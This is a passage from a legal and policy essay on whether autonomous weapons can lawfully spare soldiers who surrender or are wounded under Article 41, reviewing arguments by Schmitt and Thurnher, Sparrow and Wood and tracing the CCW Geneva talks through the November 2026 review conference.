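Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers then at the US Naval War College, argued in reply to *Losing Humanity* that it confuses whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is unlawful. Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at military targets in cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Likewise, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or be launched from a warship on the high seas far from shipping routes, because there are no civilians there to mistake for targets.

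On their account, humans still make the legal judgements, but they make them earlier. Someone sets the thresholds at which the weapon will hold fire, and a commander decides whether it will perform lawfully in a given place. As more time passes since a human last adjusted the weapon, the risk of unexpected results grows and the decision to use it becomes less reasonable. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where they are mixed has committed a war crime.

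Schmitt and Thurnher say very little about surrender and incapacity. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a sentry robot that might shoot a fallen man again. They reply that the law already prohibits attacks on people who "have surrendered or are otherwise hors de combat", and cite Article 41. This does not answer Human Rights Watch, which feared that the robot would break that rule. In a footnote on whether soldiers must capture an enemy when they could kill him, they note the view that the enemy can save himself by surrendering. They do not explain how he would surrender to a machine, or how a machine would detect that he was incapacitated.

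The desert example does not apply to hors de combat fighters either. A commander can find places without civilians, but any place with enemy soldiers may contain one who is surrendering or badly hurt, so a weapon aimed at people may have to distinguish active fighters from protected ones wherever it is used. Even in a remote desert, the crew of a burning tank may climb out with their hands raised. The legal reply still supports a narrower claim, that a commander may use a weapon that cannot recognise surrender if it is reasonable to expect that nobody it strikes will be hors de combat.

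Schmitt and Thurnher suggest a useful test for doubtful cases, which is whether a reasonable human attacker would attack if given all the information available to the weapon, from its sensors and elsewhere. They propose it for doubts about whether someone is a civilian, where the Protocol requires attackers to presume civilian status. Article 41 contains no such presumption. Still, the test could settle how "should be recognized" applies to a machine. It would be demanding for a drone with a good camera, because a soldier looking at the same picture might see raised hands that the software had missed.

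### Between launch and impact

How much a commander can know depends on how long the weapon takes to strike and how many targets it chooses among. Sparrow first considers a ship that surrenders while a torpedo is on its way, which is possible because the American Mk 48 may run for as long as forty minutes at maximum range. He argues that sinking the ship would be a tragedy but not a war crime, and that the person who fired bears no moral responsibility if the ship was a legitimate target at launch and had given no sign of surrendering. He thinks the same reasoning could cover an autonomous weapon on a "tight leash", one that strikes quickly and chooses among a few targets already under observation.

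Sparrow contrasts this with an undersea drone sent to attack all military shipping across a wide area. No human has checked whether any particular ship has surrendered. One could still argue that the person who launched the drone is responsible, and that the launch is acceptable if the chance of hitting a surrendered ship is low enough. Sparrow is not sure, and says he remains "conflicted". If attackers owe precautions to the particular person whose life is at stake, a favourable estimate made before launch may not be enough. And if launching the drone counts as attacking every ship that fits its criteria, the chance that the person who launched it is attacking a surrendered ship rises with the number of ships. If the drone itself carries out the attacks, that problem goes away, but then it is unclear who is responsible for them.

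The torpedo example helps the defenders less than it seems to, because a delay that is short for a warship may be long for infantry. A soldier can drop his rifle in seconds, and an attack wounds some people and leads others to surrender. By a drone's second strike, the situation may be very different from the one its user assessed. For weapons aimed at people, Sparrow's reasoning about the torpedo covers little more than a single quick strike on fighters whom somebody is watching.

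Even then, the human may get it wrong. The Apache crew who killed two men in Iraq in 2007 were watching them directly and understood that they wanted to surrender. The crew fired because a lawyer reportedly advised that nobody can surrender to an aircraft, a rule that Buchan considers mistaken. An ethical governor programmed with the same rule would have allowed the strike on any aircraft that carried it. With the correct rule, it would have blocked the strike regardless of the lawyer's advice, if its software had recognized the men's wish to surrender as well as the crew did.

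### Wood's defence and its concession

The fullest recent defence is Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026). Wood, a philosopher, had argued with Umbrello in 2021 that a powerless platoon might count as hors de combat. He now thinks this wide reading is arguably wrong, because enemies who are neither captured nor incapacitated can still choose to fight. The narrower reading makes a machine's task much easier, because the machine no longer needs to work out whether its targets could threaten anyone.

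Wood argues that it is up to the person surrendering to make the intention clear. He says machines can reliably recognise the usual signs of surrender, and he cites claims, though not test results, that South Korean sentry systems have long been able to do so.

On incapacity, Wood relies on the Rendulic Rule, a principle from the trials after the Second World War under which courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before firing, so they must spare some wounded enemies whom a pilot strafing the same trench could not identify. Wood would apply the same principle to autonomous weapons, so the standard would depend on their sensors and their distance from the target.

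This could reward an army for fitting poor sensors, since a weapon that detects less would have less to recognise. Wood answers that a weapon's limitations determine where a commander may use it and are not an excuse. He would have commanders weigh military necessity against proportionality case by case. But the Protocol's proportionality rule concerns harm to civilians, and it does not obviously justify risking direct attacks on people whom Article 41 protects.

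Wood's main example has the same weakness. An enemy headquarters in a city contains soldiers and between five and ten civilians. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms would kill every soldier, but only three to five civilians, whom it would mistake for armed men because they were holding things like mops or telephones. Wood concludes that the attacker must normally choose the drone, which is persuasive as far as the civilians are concerned. But the drone, unlike the bomb, has to find its targets one by one. A soldier who hears it in the next room has time to drop his weapon and raise his hands, and nothing in the example suggests that the drone would spare him.

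In a footnote, Wood accepts that autonomous weapons that guaranteed the death of every enemy combatant would be unlawful, because that would amount to denial of quarter. He concludes that all autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal means of recognising that a person is hors de combat. Without one, armies must use them in ways that make recognition unnecessary, such as single strikes that cannot kill anyone wounded by an earlier one. The drone in his example, as he describes it, meets neither condition.

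## Limits on use, and what states have decided in Geneva

Sparrow examined several ways of using autonomous weapons that would make recognition unnecessary, long before Wood suggested this approach. He concluded that each leaves some people unprotected, gives up much of the weapon's military value, or both. A government could reasonably accept some of these drawbacks.

### Ways of avoiding the problem

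One proposal is that before the weapon fires, an operator must look at the camera picture, judge whether the person in it is surrendering, and allow or refuse the strike. Sparrow points out that the operator would have to review every strike. If the operator reviewed only doubtful cases, a weapon that had mistaken a surrendering soldier for an active one would attack without review. But a weapon that needs approval could not strike when the enemy jams its radio link, or when events move too fast for the operator to decide well, and these are two of the main reasons armies want autonomy. A weapon used this way no longer fits the usual definition of an AWS, so for human targets the proposal comes close to the ban that critics want. It also protects surrendering soldiers only if the operator has a clear picture and enough time to study it.

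John Canning, an influential figure in the early American policy debate, wanted to restrict what the weapon attacks. Sparrow considers several versions of this idea. In one, the weapon attacks only unmanned systems, so there is nobody aboard to surrender. But a robotic tank may look like a crewed one, and some future vehicles may run with or without a crew. Sparrow also doubts that armies would bother to develop autonomous weapons that could fight only other machines. That seems too pessimistic, since navies already rely on close-in guns to shoot down missiles.

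Another version lets the weapon attack only forces that are firing at the time. A soldier who is shooting has neither surrendered nor been incapacitated. Sparrow expects that enemy troops would learn to stop firing whenever the weapon came within range, which would be lawful. The weapon would still be useful if its presence silenced enemy guns, but it could not attack units that were moving or waiting in position. It would also have to identify who was firing. At Goose Green, one group of Argentines may have been surrendering while another kept shooting, and a weapon that treated the whole position as hostile would have attacked both.

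Canning also suggested aiming at the enemy's weapons instead of the people using them, and imagined machines that would destroy rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow doubts that this is practical, because a strike on an artillery piece can kill its crew and a strike on a naval gun can hole the ship. He makes a similar objection to arming the machines with "non-lethal" weapons, because a rubber bullet can hit someone in the temple and gas can suffocate an asthmatic. People who have surrendered also have a right not to be attacked with these weapons. Still, most people would survive a rubber bullet, so "non-lethal" weapons would make the machines' mistakes much less deadly, though not lawful.

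Electronic surrender beacons would require every military unit to carry a device that broadcasts an agreed signal on an agreed frequency, and autonomous weapons would hold fire when they received it. Tanks, ships and aircraft could easily carry one, but Sparrow finds it harder to imagine every infantry unit doing so, and "wildly implausible" that insurgents would. The weapon would still have to recognise raised hands and white flags unless states agreed that a beacon was the only way to surrender to it. Under that agreement, a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender to the weapon at all.

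Sparrow thinks people could reasonably disagree about whether such a policy would be acceptable, since nobody can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds. But Article 41 is a strong argument against the policy, because the article does not prescribe how a soldier must surrender. Beacons would also do little for the wounded, since an unconscious soldier cannot switch one on.

Sparrow thinks the most promising option is to confine autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. Surrender is rare in air-to-air combat. Warships signal it with flags and lights, which machines can already read fairly well, and submarines can signal it by surfacing or by underwater telephone. Sparrow's example is the American Mk 60 CAPTOR, a mine containing a torpedo, which targeted only submerged enemy submarines. A submarine that surfaced to surrender was no longer a target,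 so the mine needed no software to recognise surrender.

Tanks are harder, because a tank whose crew has surrendered still looks like a tank. The weapon would have to detect the reversed turret and the open hatches, and a badly wounded crew may be unable to give either sign. The restriction also rules out using these weapons in infantry combat in cities and jungle, which is its purpose for people worried about soldiers on foot. The ICRC has asked states to adopt a similar restriction as law, in talks that have gone on for more than a decade.

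### The Geneva talks and the rolling text

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that has a separate protocol for each type of weapon it regulates. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work.

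The GGE's instructions have become more specific. In 2021 the CCW's parties instructed it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair then produced successive drafts, which diplomats call the rolling text. At the GGE's September 2025 session, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

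The 18 December draft of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) prohibits making civilians the object of an attack by lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), but it has no matching sentence about people who are hors de combat. It mentions combatants only in a general clause, under which custom, humanity and the public conscience continue to protect them and civilians in cases that no treaty covers.

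The draft does not specifically mention fighters who surrender or are wounded, so they depend on its general rules. States may use the weapons only in accordance with IHL, and may not use any weapon that cannot comply with it or whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". The omission removes no legal protection, because Article 41 is part of IHL for the states it binds. In practice, though, engineers and military lawyers who use the text as a checklist would see civilians listed and might never test how a weapon responds to someone surrendering.

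Some of the draft's practical measures would help indirectly. The draft calls on states to limit how long a weapon operates, over what area, and how many times it may engage. A weapon limited to one strike within a minute of launch leaves less time for someone to surrender unnoticed than one that searches for targets for several hours. The draft also calls for a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in time, but this helps a surrendering soldier only if somebody sees him.

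The most relevant measure calls for states to restrict use to "military objects", but it would have been a weak basis for arguing that they had agreed not to target soldiers with autonomous weapons. Read literally, it would rule out using these weapons against people, because a soldier is not an object. However, its stated purpose is to reduce harm to civilians and civilian property, and it belongs to a list of things that states "should" do.

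### Two provisions the ICRC wanted

The measure did not last. In the draft final report of July 2026, the restriction on targets was gone. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, objected to its removal and pointed out that versions of it had appeared in both the May and the December 2025 drafts. The ICRC also objected that the text still contained no ban on anti-personnel AWS. It said the two gaps "significantly undermine the effectiveness" of the text, and proposed a provision to fill each of them:

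- States would prohibit developing or using LAWS that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person triggers, or whose target profile represents one or more people. This would apply in all circumstances.
- States would restrict the use of LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

The first provision deals directly with soldiers who surrender or are wounded. The ICRC argued for it partly because it doubts that weapons aimed at people can spare these soldiers, and partly because police forces, armed groups or criminals might get hold of such weapons. The second provision is mainly about civilians. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers but returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to lose its military character in that time.

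Even together, the provisions would let a weapon whose target profile represents a tank lawfully search for tanks. If a crew signals surrender by turning the turret to the rear and standing on the hull, the weapon might still strike the tank and kill them. The ICRC's proposal would remove the hardest cases, those of soldiers on foot, but weapons aimed at vehicles would still need some way to recognise surrender, or a commander who could stop them in time.

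The ICRC supported the draft even without the two additions. It urged states to adopt the text as a basis for treaty negotiations in 2027, and praised its requirements for human control and for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". The draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. At a discussion of the chair's text in January, some participants had complained that earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks.

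The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. The Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that states agreed they should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit target types, duration and area, and be able to stop the weapons where feasible. The GGE report also says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

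The group left out the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. It also left out a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, although that ban had wide support. In a later working paper described by 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only reaffirmed general principles of IHL.

The report's definition excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the time of the strike. A munition sent at one chosen group of soldiers at a set time may therefore fall outside the report's measures, even though one of the soldiers could surrender before it arrives. Article 41 would still apply to that attack.

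### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what the GGE should do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of the year. On 29 October, 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained.

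Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees, suggested a slower one (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted a non-binding document and more time.

| | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
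|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. 日本時事新聞 reports that the United States also said in its working paper that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS. The American position is partly right about surrendering and wounded fighters, because existing law already prohibits the attacks that critics fear. But the prohibition sets no standard for how reliable a weapon must be before a commander may use it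 against people, and the argument about civilians does not provide one.

Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a swissinfo report reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The most detailed account of how the proposal failed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the text were in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. On Friday delegates considered a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

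At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold also reports that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

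ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the same result, an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it negatively. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

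The conference's final document, as 日本時事新聞 summarises it, instructs the GGE to draft an instrument specifying which IHL principles and requirements apply to LAWS and how to implement them. The group must also consider whether states need to codify or develop the law further. In its 2028 report, it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group had to produce only elements of an instrument. But the group still works by consensus, so a single state can block a recommendation for a protocol.

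### What the mandate means for people who surrender

The conference did not change the legal protection of a soldier who surrenders to an autonomous weapon. The new mandate requires the GGE to work out how existing law applies, which gives states a chance to make that protection more precise. The GGE could settle how the words "should be recognized" in Article 41 apply to a machine. It could also tell states to test whether anti-personnel AWS recognize people who are surrendering or lying wounded before using the weapons. Neither step requires a ban, so the United States might find them easier to accept.

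The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people will be harder to adopt. The mandate lets states discuss developing the law, so any of them can propose the ban again when the GGE meets in March 2027. But the mandate no longer refers to prohibitions and restrictions, and the governments that opposed negotiations can block the ban at every stage until 2028.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW. The General Assembly decides by majority, so opponents could not stop it from starting treaty talks. The armies of states that joined the resulting treaty would have to follow any limits it set on targeting people, but the treaty would place no new duties on the United States or Russia unless they joined too.
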